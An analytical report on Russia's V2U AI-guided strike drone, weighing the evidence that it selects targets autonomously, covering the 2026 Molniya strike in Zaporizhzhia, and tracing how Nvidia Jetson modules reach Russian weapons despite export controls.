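# Ukraine's 2025 disclosure of Russia's AI-guided V2U strike drone

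## What did Ukrainian intelligence disclose, and how would the drone work?

The V2U is a small Russian loitering munition, a drone that can search an area for a target and destroys itself when it strikes with its warhead. Russian forces have used it in Ukraine since early 2025. On 9 June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the Main Intelligence Directorate of the Ministry of Defence (GUR), published a list of its parts and said that the drone finds and selects targets on its own using artificial intelligence. It would do this with a Jetson Orin, a small computer module that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and drones. If the GUR is right, Russia is regularly using a weapon in combat that relies on software rather than a person to choose what to strike.

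### The statement of 9 June 2025

The GUR released its findings on War and Sanctions, its public website on the foreign parts in Russian weapons and the firms behind them. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency used to run the site. The GUR relaunched it on 1 June 2024 with data on about 3,000 components, according to B4Ukraine's *Ukraine launches improved database on sponsors and supporters of Russia’s war*. By May 2025 it covered more than 4,600 components from 164 weapons, according to *War&Sanctions* by the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO, and DroneXL (2026) reported 5,534 components from 190 weapons in March 2026. The V2U entry was in one sense routine, since the site covered many other weapons. The GUR also named two Russian and two Chinese companies that supply or assemble parts for the V2U.

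The GUR was more confident about the drone's targeting than about its navigation. It stated without qualification that the drone's key feature is its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", as translated in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). According to *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (Interfax-Ukraine, 2025), the GUR said that the drone has only one GPS module, which "probably" means the Russians have given up on satellite navigation, and that it "presumably" navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground. The portal's technical entry makes a weaker claim about targeting than the statement does. It lists detection and recognition of objects, with "automatic targeting possible", as quoted in *AI-enabled Russian loitering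 munition built on NVIDIA, Sony & Intel components* (Vincent, 2025). This describes a capability but does not establish whether Russian crews rely on it in combat.

### Why both armies want drones that need no radio link

Most small attack drones at the front depend on radio. A pilot steers by live video from the drone's camera, which is why soldiers call these craft first-person-view, or FPV, drones. Electronic warfare jams or deceives the radio links and satellite navigation signals on which such drones rely. In *Mass Precision Strike*, Justin Bronk and Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute in London explain that navigation satellites broadcast at very low power. A jammer can drown out their signals by saturating the frequencies, or transmit false ones so that the receiver computes a wrong position. The command link is vulnerable because jamming affects the receiver, and as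 a drone flies deeper into enemy territory, its receiver gets closer to the enemy's jammers and further from its own pilot. The pilot may still receive video after the drone has stopped receiving commands.

Both armies have tried two ways to get around jamming. One is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. But the cable adds weight and reduces range and payload, and each drone still needs a pilot. The other is to have software on the drone do part of the pilot's work. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) traces this approach back to at least mid-2023, when both sides began to concentrate on machine vision software, which stores an image of a target and keeps tracking it even if the target moves or the radio link fails. Progress was slow, and in 2024 both sides put more of their effort into fibre-optic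 drones. On 2 June 2025, a week before the GUR's statement, the institute judged that neither side had yet used AI drones on the battlefield at scale.

### Sightings before the disclosure

The GUR says it first spotted the V2U in September 2024 at a "Tanker Day" celebration in Kazan, the capital of Russia's Tatarstan republic. In Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, John Hardie reported that photographs from 8 September show cadets of the city's tank command school with what appear to be V2Us. He wrote that it was unclear which company had developed the drone. Its first known combat use was in February 2025 in Ukraine's north-eastern Sumy region.

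Much of what the public learned about the V2U that spring came from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio and communications specialist who works closely with the military and has inspected recovered V2Us. In early May he described strike drones of an unknown type, with AI on board, that had spread from Sumy to eastern Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine’s electronic warfare* (2025). On 16 May he wrote that they were flying 30 to 50 sorties a day in three areas of the front. At that rate, Russia would use 900 to 1,500 drones in a month, which seems too many for a niche experiment. But this is one observer's estimate, and the Institute for the Study of War described the flights as tests, in groups of two to six.

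Beskrestnov thought the Russians were using these flights to train the drone's software. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that this explanation works only if Russia gets the drones back or can otherwise retrieve what they recorded. A loitering munition that hits its target can't be recovered, so it would have to send its pictures over its data link during the flight.

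By early June, the Institute for the Study of War had already publicly described an unnamed drone with a Jetson module, a laser rangefinder, a high-resolution camera and a fast storage drive, and had relayed reports that it needs no operator to authorise a strike. The GUR added an official account, a fuller parts list and the names of suppliers.

### The drone and its parts

The V2U has a wingspan of 1.2 metres, takes off from a catapult and flies with a propeller driven by an electric motor. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, which draws on the GUR's data, gives a cruising speed of 60 km/h, a flight time of up to an hour and a payload of up to 3.5 kg. The warhead weighs 2.9 kg and combines a shaped charge, which concentrates the explosion to pierce armour, with fragmentation and incendiary effects. According to Calibre Defence, available footage shows that the drone can dive almost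 vertically, which makes it harder to intercept in the final moments than Russia's main loitering munition, the Lancet, which approaches at a shallower angle.

Published estimates of the drone's range run from 40 km to more than 100 km, and not all of them fit this specification. In an hour at 60 km/h, the drone would cover 60 km in still air if it spent no time searching. Beskrestnov's lower estimate of 40 to 60 km agrees with that, but his other figure, 80 km, would require 80 minutes at cruising speed or a steady tailwind of 20 km/h. The figure of 100 km or more is for a version with a petrol engine. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* reports that the electric drone probes as far as 60 km behind the front line, which would leave no range for the flight from the launch site to the front. Twenty minutes of circling would use up 20 km of range, so an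 electric V2U that searches for its targets probably does so within about 40 km of its catapult.

The drone's main camera has a 12.3-megapixel Sony sensor. A remote pilot could watch its images, navigation software could compare them with stored ones, and recognition software could search them for vehicles. A downward-pointing laser rangefinder measures the distance to the ground. The 128-gigabyte solid-state drive has ample room for images of the terrain.

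The GUR based its inference about satellite navigation on the drone's single GPS module. Bronk and Watling describe the usual protection against jamming as receiving on several frequencies or from several satellite systems and comparing the results. A drone with one simple receiver has little of this protection, so its designers presumably did not count on having a signal. Alternatively, they may have left out extra receivers to save money and weight on a small, single-use weapon. The rangefinder and storage drive make the GUR's inference more plausible than the GPS module alone does.

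The radio is an LTE modem, like those in mobile phones, with a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator. It lets a Russian pilot fly the V2U as an FPV drone, sending commands and receiving video through Ukraine's own phone network, so the Russians don't need a chain of relay stations. Ukraine can't jam those frequencies without also cutting off Ukrainian phones in the area. Investigators no longer found a modem in V2Us from late 2025. The drone also carries an ordinary Wi-Fi adapter, and Hardie suggests that several V2Us could exchange data over LTE or Wi-Fi.

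All the software runs on the Jetson Orin. Modules of this family are small and cheap for their computing power, and Calibre Defence notes that Western drone makers such as Helsing and Skydio also use Jetson computers. A carrier board from the Chinese firm Leetop connects the module to power, cameras and other parts. The GUR's statement names the board as the A203, and Militarnyi and Calibre Defence follow it, but Long War Journal calls it the A603. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, also gives A603 and links to Leetop's product page for that model. Tracing the sale requires the right number, but the difference hardly matters for what the drone can do, since the module does the computing.

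Hardie shows photographs of several V2U variants, and Bondar reports a reconnaissance version that carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute.

### Finding the way without satellites

A drone without satellite signals can use inertial navigation. Sensors measure how it turns and accelerates, and software adds up these movements from a known starting point. Each measurement contains a small error and the errors accumulate, so the computed position drifts further from the true one the longer the drone flies. The drone therefore needs to correct its position occasionally, which it can do using pictures of the ground.

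In outline, the method starts before the flight, when the crew loads images of the terrain in which each point has known coordinates. In the air, the inertial estimate gives the drone's approximate position. The software compares the current camera picture with the stored images of that area to find the place where roads, rivers and the edges of woods line up best. It takes the coordinates of that place as the drone's new position, corrects the accumulated drift, and repeats the process.

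*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 Ukrainian investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN into Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated by image matching in the 1980s. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile uses the same method, with an optical unit and an Intel 386 processor running at about 25 MHz in a block that weighs about 20 kg. A hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card is now powerful enough to do the same job, and Russia fits a module of this kind to several of its drones.

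The rangefinder allows a second method, which compares terrain heights instead of pictures. A drone that flies low and level can record how the ground rises and falls beneath it and look for the same profile on a stored map. Long War Journal and Calibre Defence both consider this a possible use of the V2U's rangefinder, though Calibre Defence also says the device may only measure altitude.

Bronk and Watling write that contour matching does not work under low cloud or over ground that is flat, featureless or covered in snow. This is a serious limit in a Ukrainian winter. Image matching works less well when the land no longer looks like its photograph, as happens where months of shelling have torn up fields and flattened villages. Bronk and Watling judge that these techniques tend to be accurate enough to bring a munition over its target area, but not to hit a particular object in it. The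 drone therefore needs another guidance method for the final approach.

### From a picture to a target

Two pieces of software can take over at that point, and accounts of AI drones often treat them as one. The object detector finds objects in an image. Terminal guidance steers the drone towards a target that a person or software has already chosen.

Developers train an object detector on many pictures in which people have marked and labeled objects such as tanks, trucks and howitzers. For each new camera frame, the trained program returns a list of possible objects, each with a box around part of the image, a label, and a score for how strongly the picture matches the label. The program drops any that score below a threshold set by the developers. Lowering the threshold catches more real vehicles but also produces more false alarms. A score of 0.9 for "truck" does not indicate who is in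 the truck, and a person or another rule in the software must still decide whether anything on the list is a target.

Bondar writes that the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a well-known and publicly available object detector. She adds that the drone recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". These statements are hard to reconcile, because detectors such as YOLOv5 ordinarily sort objects into named classes.

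How well the drone can recognise a target depends on the type of target. Armoured vehicles and howitzers look distinctive, and Calibre Defence considers recognising them very achievable. But both armies use civilian cars for much of their traffic to and from the front, and images of a car don't show whether soldiers are using it unless the camera catches them getting in wearing uniform. Bronk and Watling also regard image recognition as vulnerable to camouflage and decoys if it has no outside data or human oversight.

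Terminal guidance is automatic steering towards an already chosen target in the last part of a flight. It takes less computing than identifying a target, because the software only has to find the same patch of the image in each new frame and steer the drone to keep that patch in the right position. Bondar describes the version on the Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced Russian fixed-wing attack drone that is a separate weapon from the V2U. The Molniya's operator designates a target and locks on to it. The onboard software then follows a contrast-rich moving object and corrects the course, and the attack continues even if jamming cuts the link. The software does not identify what kind of object it is following.

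Even this simpler task can fail. The Institute for the Study of War cites footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. It also quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who still called the technology "raw" in May 2025. He said homing normally works on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances but has trouble with moving targets, and that FPV cameras cannot recognise a target 500 metres away. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives a longer range for locking on, up to 2 km. A jammer loses its effect over this final stretch, which at the V2U's cruising speed takes half a minute from 500 metres and two minutes from 2 km.

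The choice of computer weakly suggests that the drone was designed to detect and classify potential targets. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN report that hobbyist-class boards are enough for image-matching navigation and terminal guidance, whereas a Jetson Orin also allows a drone to detect and classify potential targets. A designer who wanted only the first two functions could therefore have saved money with a hobbyist-class board. But CSIS describes target recognition on small, inexpensive chips, and a designer may also buy a stronger module than necessary because it is easy to program or available.

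### Three degrees of human control

What a drone's software does has to be kept apart from what its operator decides, and for that it helps to distinguish three arrangements.

In remote piloting, a person sees the target on a screen, decides to attack it and steers the drone all the way into it. A V2U with a working LTE link can operate this way. If someone jams the link, the attack usually fails.

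With terminal guidance, a person picks the target and software finishes the attack. The Molniya works this way once its operator has locked on. The person chooses a particular object they have seen, even if they can no longer call the drone back after the link breaks. Terminal guidance also includes systems in which software proposes targets and a person approves one, as long as the drone cannot strike without that approval.

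The GUR says the V2U can select targets autonomously, meaning that its software chooses the specific object to strike. Before launching such a weapon, people train the detector, decide which kinds of object count as targets, and choose the area to send it to, but they don't know which vehicle it will hit.

Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN explain another set of terms that military writers often use. A human is "in the loop" if an operator must make the final decision to attack, "on the loop" if the system can attack by itself while an operator watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene. Remote piloting and terminal guidance both keep a human in the loop. Autonomous target selection can fall into either of the other two categories, depending in practice on whether the operator has a radio link to stop the drone.

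The V2U's camera, Jetson Orin and LTE modem are compatible with all three arrangements, so the hardware is little help in determining which one the drone uses. The same V2U could fly with a pilot on one mission and without one on the next. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN say more generally that a system that finds and classifies targets but waits for an operator's approval is one step away from a system that does not wait, and that existing components are enough to take that step.

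## How strong is the evidence that the V2U chooses its own targets?

The GUR's statement that the V2U searches for and selects targets on its own combines several claims, and some have stronger evidence than others. The V2U certainly carries a computer. There is good evidence that Russian drones of this kind carry software that recognises objects, and the V2U can probably navigate without satellites. In V2Us that have no radio link, software probably picks the target with no person involved, but the published evidence does not prove this. The claim that several V2Us coordinate their attacks has the weakest support, because it rests on interpretations of how they flew.

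### The computer and its software

The GUR's photographs of the components and Beskrestnov's inspections of recovered V2Us leave little doubt about the hardware, but the presence of a Jetson shows only that a drone could run an object detector. Evidence that Russian drones do run one comes from data stored on downed drones, which Beskrestnov described in an interview with the Ukrainian outlet Strana. According to *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026), an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that quotes the interview, he said that most of this data is encrypted, but that the part he can open includes the names of objects the neural network works with, such as tank, car, railway and locomotive. He was speaking of Molniyas there, but he added that Russian drones run version five of YOLO, the same detector that Bondar reports for the V2U.

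Those names help clarify an apparent contradiction in Bondar's account. She writes that the V2U recognises things by contrast, shape and motion and not by semantic classification, but sorting objects into tanks and locomotives is semantic classification. She describes the standard Molniya's homing software in almost the same terms, which fit there because that software only follows an object that an operator has already marked. Perhaps the V2U runs both a detector that sorts objects into classes and a tracker that follows one of them by contrast. If it had only the tracker, it would follow whatever stood out in the picture, and calling that "selecting a target" would overstate what it does.

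Beskrestnov offers the V2U's storage drive as further evidence. It used to hold 128 gigabytes, and he now finds drives of two, three and sometimes four terabytes. He concludes that the neural networks keep growing, but the bigger drives don't show this, because a YOLOv5 network takes up a few hundred megabytes at most and the original drive had room for hundreds of them. Terrain images or recorded video would fill terabytes much sooner, so the bigger drives are better evidence for navigation or data collection than for targeting.

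The case for navigation without satellites is fairly good. The rangefinder and storage are decent evidence for it, and Bondar reports flight profiles that follow the terrain and keep the drone low without GPS. Oddly, the GUR hedged this claim but not the one about target selection, even though the same parts would suit a piloted drone just as well. The GUR may have had unpublished software or intercepted messages. Or its press statement may have gone further than its technical staff did, since the portal entry that Vincent quotes is more cautious.

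Press reports went further than the GUR. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* says the computer lets the drone identify and engage targets "without human intervention". The GUR had mentioned only searching for and selecting targets, which could also describe a drone that waits for an operator's approval before it strikes.

### What a missing modem proves

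The V2Us that Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 had LTE modems, so a Russian pilot could have chosen the target. Strikes by drones with modems are weak evidence of autonomous selection. Bondar reports that drones recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. According to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, Beskrestnov counted at least three V2Us without such a system and concluded that the drone now navigates and attacks by itself.

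If a drone has no link to its operator, the operator cannot approve a target during the flight, correct a mistake or call off the attack. That rules out remote piloting and the kind of terminal guidance used on the standard Molniya, where a person marks an object on a live picture.

But a crew can set a target before launch, as crews have long done with cruise missiles. They load the coordinates of a building, and perhaps a picture of it, and the drone finds its way there and dives. In that case a person has chosen the target, and the missing modem only means that the crew can't change it after launch.

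Preset coordinates could explain V2U strikes on a depot, or on a howitzer that stays in position, but not on traffic on a road. At 60 km/h the drone needs 40 minutes to cover 40 km, and by then a truck that the Russians spotted before launch will probably have moved. If V2Us without a modem regularly hit moving vehicles, software must be picking those vehicles. Footage of a few such strikes, together with the wreckage, would nearly settle the question. Bondar describes what the later drones lacked but doesn't connect any of them to a particular strike.

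She does say that the drones without communications still had a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. The designers could have switched to a cheaper board when they removed the modem. There are other reasons to keep a Jetson, but finding such a powerful computer on a drone with no communications makes it more likely than not that this version chooses its own targets.

On 26 February 2026 Beskrestnov reported that the Russians, who had earlier removed the V2U's modem, had fitted the drone with a Chinese mesh modem, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems into V2U Strike Drones*. In a mesh network each drone can relay signals for the others, so a line of drones can carry an operator's commands further than a single radio could. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* adds that the modem operates at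 1600–1800 MHz and that the Russians use similar ones on Molniyas and several other drones.

In an April 2026 report, Bondar treats the loss of the LTE modem as "a clear transition toward fully autonomous operation". The February find makes that transition less clear. Russia may build V2Us with and without links for different missions, or its engineers may have wanted a link so they could see what the drones were attacking. A mesh modem also doesn't prove that a person approves each strike, since the drones could use it only to share their positions with one another.

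### Seven drones over Velykyi Burluk

The most detailed account of V2Us in action dates from May 2025, when seven of them struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. According to Long War Journal, Beskrestnov thought the drones had detected a cluster of vehicles near a branch of Nova Poshta, a Ukrainian parcel company, and people at a nearby market, and had selected them as targets. The drones formed a circle before diving, and he believed they used the different colours painted on their wings to recognise each other and stay in formation.

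John Hardie sees two possible explanations if the targets really were civilian and the drones really identified them without help. The software may be unable to tell some military targets from civilian ones, or the Russians may have programmed it to target civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often drive them. Beskrestnov said in a later interview that Russian developers have taught their network to recognize Nova Poshta, a parcel company, which is relevant to the second explanation. If they had already done so by May 2025, the drones may have made no mistake, and whoever put the company on the target list would be responsible.

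It is also possible that people chose the targets during the flight. The V2Us recovered in the following weeks had LTE modems, and these seven probably did too. A pilot who saw parked vehicles on one drone's video could have sent the others to the same place, and drones waiting for a decision would naturally circle. This seriously weakens the overall case, because the fullest description of V2U behaviour comes from a time when a person could have been in control, and there is no comparable account of an attack by drones that nobody could control.

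Bondar makes a stronger claim, writing that the seven drones "deviated from a preplanned mission" after detecting vehicles and civilians. An investigator would need the mission plan to know this, for example from the memory of an unexploded drone, but she doesn't mention anyone recovering it. She still concludes that the behaviour indicates autonomous target selection and decision-making by the group.

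She is more cautious about coordination, at least in the body of the report, where she calls the idea that onboard cameras read the wing markings "inferential" and says nobody can confirm it with certainty. Her executive summary omits this caveat and lists the markings as part of observed battlefield behaviour. She also describes formations of six or seven drones that fly at staggered heights, scatter when air defences hit one of them, and regroup afterwards.

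People on the ground can see drones circle and scatter, but they can't see why. Drones that take off a minute apart, follow the same route and have the same instruction to circle at the end would also look like a formation. The painted wings might help a launch crew tell its aircraft apart. Hardie points out that the GUR did not address swarming. The swarming claim would be much stronger if someone found software on a V2U trained to recognise the markings.

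### Many reports, few witnesses

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged it premature to talk of an immediate AI drone revolution. Ten months later Bondar judged that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the institute was mainly asking whether either army used AI drones in large numbers, while Bondar was asking whether Russia had fielded even one such system. The institute had also relayed reports of a drone, evidently the V2U, that strikes without an operator's approval. By the time Bondar wrote, she knew about the drones without modems, which are a good reason for more confidence.

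"Likely" seems right for those drones. But Bondar's chapter on the V2U mostly omits the word, and she applies a stricter standard to another Russian weapon, the Lancet. Its maker, ZALA Aero, said it had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the footage looked like the work of a human operator, so Bondar doubts that the final approach was autonomous. Her V2U chapter includes no such flight-path analysis, though it would be an obvious test. Other experts are more cautious about Russian and Ukrainian drones generally. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that both countries had deployed semi-autonomous drones and were racing to develop fully autonomous ones.

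Much of the apparent agreement about the V2U comes from reports repeating the same few sources. The institute's description comes from a Ukrainian radio-warfare expert, almost certainly Beskrestnov, since it uses his figure of 30 to 50 drones a day. Long War Journal relies on Beskrestnov and the GUR, and adds the condition "if these reports are true". Bondar interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts for her study, but her V2U chapter also links to the GUR's portal, Beskrestnov's Telegram channel and Long War Journal. In November 2026, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN still cited Ukrainian intelligence as the source for the existence of drones that choose their own targets. Calibre Defence found it hard to assess how useful the autonomous targeting is, because it is not clear what the Russians have trained the drones to attack.

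The two main remaining sources are not independent of each other. Beskrestnov was working closely with the Ukrainian military when he first described the drone, and he later became an adviser to the defence minister.

Ukraine also benefits from the attention. The War and Sanctions portal exists to expose foreign suppliers, and an American AI computer in a weapon that chooses its own targets attracts more interest than an ordinary component. Beskrestnov argues that Russia has overtaken Ukraine in running neural networks on drones, which helps the case for spending more money on Ukrainian ones. These motives don't make the claims false. Publishing a false parts list would be risky because manufacturers can check the photographs, and a pure propagandist would probably not have hedged about navigation. But the motives are a reason to give less weight to claims that outsiders cannot check, including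 the claim that the V2U chooses targets autonomously.

Russian sources add little evidence. In August 2026, the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* that deputy defence minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov had said Russian forces were increasingly using FPV drones with elements of AI that could find and strike targets by themselves. This is an official Russian claim to the kind of ability that the GUR described, but the report does not name the V2U or explain how the drones choose a target or whether an operator has to approve the strike.

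The specialists RT consulted praised Russia's progress and expected AI drones to become ordinary equipment soon. But the article's details about the V2U come from Beskrestnov, and RT presents them as a Ukrainian admission. Ukraine wants to portray the drone as dangerous and Russia wants to portray it as advanced, so their agreement adds little evidence that it chooses its own targets.

### The Molniya strike of July 2026

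Investigators had better evidence for a different Russian drone, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026, one flew towards a gas station in the south-eastern city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. The officials and experts he interviewed said that software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, once the drone was close. On the standard Molniya, an operator makes that choice.

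Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that the drones in these attacks had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Ukrainian officials said its Jetson Orin was not encrypted, so they could look at the terrain images it used for navigation and at code that showed which kinds of object its developers had trained it to recognise and attack.

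The published case for the V2U lacks this last kind of evidence. Bondar mentions that Ukrainians have recovered V2U software, but cites it only as a sign that Russia is working on further versions, including one for deliveries, and does not say which targets the software lists. A drone without an antenna may still be flying to a preset point, but this is much less likely if it also carries a working detector and a list of things to attack.

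The evidence from the Zaporizhzhia case is also incomplete. Outsiders cannot check the officials' account of what the code contained. The officials showed reporters debris from two drones of this type, but as Meduza notes, the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the article. That drone hit a wall first, so its intended target is an inference. A person had already chosen the gas station, so the software was choosing among objects at a single site. The GUR's claim about the V2U suggests much more freedom, with the drone searching for targets along the front. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the Molniya to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

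Bondar told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. Other accounts made broader claims. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cites experts who called them the first deaths, which would include those of soldiers, that Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, wrote that it may be the first time Russia deployed a drone that could target and detonate based entirely on an onboard AI's determinations. If the GUR was right about the V2U, Russia had deployed such a drone more than a year earlier.

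These may not have been the first such deaths in the war. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer described a battlefield test two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died.

Bondar's statement is also hard to reconcile with her own report, which says that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Those casualties may all have been injuries, and neither she nor Hardie says that anyone died at Velykyi Burluk. She may also regard the earlier attacks as reported but not documented. Either way, Bondar considers the V2U fully autonomous but did not count any of its strikes as a documented case of software choosing a target and killing civilians.

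## How did an American computer module reach a Russian weapon, and could export controls stop it?

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and American law forbids others from sending its computers there without a licence. The Jetson Orin in the V2U most likely reached Russia through China, but nobody has publicly traced the sale. Export controls probably make such modules more expensive and harder to get, but they are unlikely to stop production of the V2U because each drone needs only one small, cheap computer.

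### Chinese parts around an American computer

Most of the V2U's components are Chinese. Militarnyi lists a motor from Shanghai Dualsky Models, a speed controller from T-MOTOR and Leetop's carrier board. Hubina also lists the servos, GPS module, rangefinder and solid-state drive. The modem has a Russian label but Chinese components. The camera sensor is from Sony in Japan, a relay is from TE Connectivity in Ireland, and a microcontroller is from Switzerland. The Jetson and an Intel Wi-Fi adapter are American. These are civilian products, and people who build model aircraft and hobby robots buy many of them too.

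In *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, Kohanets identifies three of the four companies that the GUR named: Khimevraziya in Russia, and Shenzhen Hi-Link Electronic and Wavetel Technology in China. He doesn't say which parts each one supplied, so we can't tell from his account who sold the Jetson. In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, the American lawyer Mitch Jackson treats the GUR's designation as a lead that still needs evidence tested in court (Jackson, 2026). An entry on the GUR's portal also doesn't freeze a company's money or stop its trade. Only governments can do that, and it is unclear whether any has acted against these four companies.

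### The same module in other weapons

Less than three weeks after the V2U disclosure, the GUR added another Jetson to its portal. *Computer module NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit* (2025), dated 27 June, records one in the MS001, a variant of the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone. A Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, called the MS001 a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target by itself. But he also listed a radio modem among its parts, so, as with the early V2Us, it is unclear whether a person could be choosing the target.

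On 12 August 2026 the GUR reported finding a Jetson Orin module in the S-71M Monochrome, a new Russian air-launched cruise missile. Its statement, *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026), is more cautious than its earlier disclosure and says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. According to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*, this version of the module went on sale a year after Nvidia closed its Russian offices, so it cannot come from stock that Russia bought before the war. OODA Loop also reports 35 export-controlled components in the missile, but the GUR's statement says the 35 were found across several weapons, including Geran drones and the Kinzhal missile.

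For a CSIS report, Bondar counted the drone parts in the portal's data as of January 2026 that could support AI. There were 705: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. American companies accounted for about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors, or over half of the total. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 percent.

This is compatible with a V2U made mostly of Chinese parts. Bondar left out motors, servos and speed controllers, which make up much of the drone's Chinese content. She also sorted components by where the manufacturer is headquartered, not by where they were made or who sold them, so a Jetson that a Russian buyer gets from a shop in Shenzhen still counts as American. She calls China the main channel through which such components reach Russia. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological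 Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) says that Russian developers rely increasingly on Chinese components to put AI into drones, which is true of the V2U's carrier board but not of its processor.

Her category of AI-relevant processors includes every processor that could theoretically support AI functions. Swiss companies supplied more than a fifth of them, and the best-known Swiss-based chipmaker, STMicroelectronics, mainly sells microcontrollers and other simple chips to industry. A microcontroller can run a motor but is far too slow to search live video for trucks. The count is therefore better evidence that Russian drones depend on Western electronics in general than that they depend on Western AI computers. Jackson searched the portal in November 2026 and found nine records for Nvidia among 6,377. Each record covers one type of part in one type of weapon, so the nine could represent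 a handful of modules or many thousands.

### Possible routes to Russia

Nvidia sells Jetsons to distributors, which supply shops and manufacturers. Leetop may have sold a complete computer with the module installed to a customer who passed it on to Russia, or a Russian assembler may have bought the board and the module separately. There is no public evidence that Leetop knew where its board was going.

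Bondar describes the V2U's Jetson as a developer kit, which makes the route harder to reconstruct. A developer kit normally comes with Nvidia's carrier board, so it wouldn't need Leetop's. Perhaps the assemblers took the module out of the kit, or different V2Us contain different computers, or the name on the portal is imprecise. Whether it was a kit or a bare module would matter to an investigator, because students and engineers buy kits from ordinary shops, while manufacturers order bare modules in bulk from distributors.

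Customs records show how Nvidia products in general reach Russia. In December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle published an analysis of records since the 2022 invasion that found at least $108 million worth of Nvidia hardware and more than 300 sellers, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). Most of the hardware was already under American or EU sanctions when it was shipped. China featured prominently, but there were also sellers in Thailand, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and Finland. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* adds that the Finnish company Luminor supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Luminor's chief executive faces charges of violating sanctions.

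Jackson cites a 2024 Reuters report, based on data from the research group C4ADS, that about $17.6 million in Nvidia goods entered Russia through Hong Kong sellers between August and December 2023. The shipments included the Jetson TX2, an older relative of the V2U's Orin module. ZALA, the maker of the Lancet, has used a TX2 in a reconnaissance drone.

The true total is probably well above $108 million, because a chip can cross the border inside another company's product. TechSpot reports that an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months of 2024, 998 of them with Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Those servers were worth about $300 million, nearly three times Yle's figure for all Nvidia hardware since the invasion. A Jetson inside a Leetop computer could likewise appear in the records as a Chinese computer, with no mention of Nvidia.

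### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia responded to the MS001 find in July 2025. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, a spokesperson described Jetson Orins as consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups, not designed for military purposes and "not available in Russia". The spokesperson said Nvidia would cut off any distributor it found violating export controls.

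Nvidia's claim about availability can only refer to official sales, since Ukrainians were taking the modules out of Russian drones. By its own description, the company sells to students and startups all over the world, so it cannot vet each buyer as an arms manufacturer would. The threat to distributors takes effect only after somebody discovers a violation.

By August 2026, Nvidia had conceded to The New York Times that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels" and that it cannot track products after selling them, according to OODA Loop. Jackson reports that Nvidia also confirmed that the modules photographed in recovered drones were Jetson Orins.

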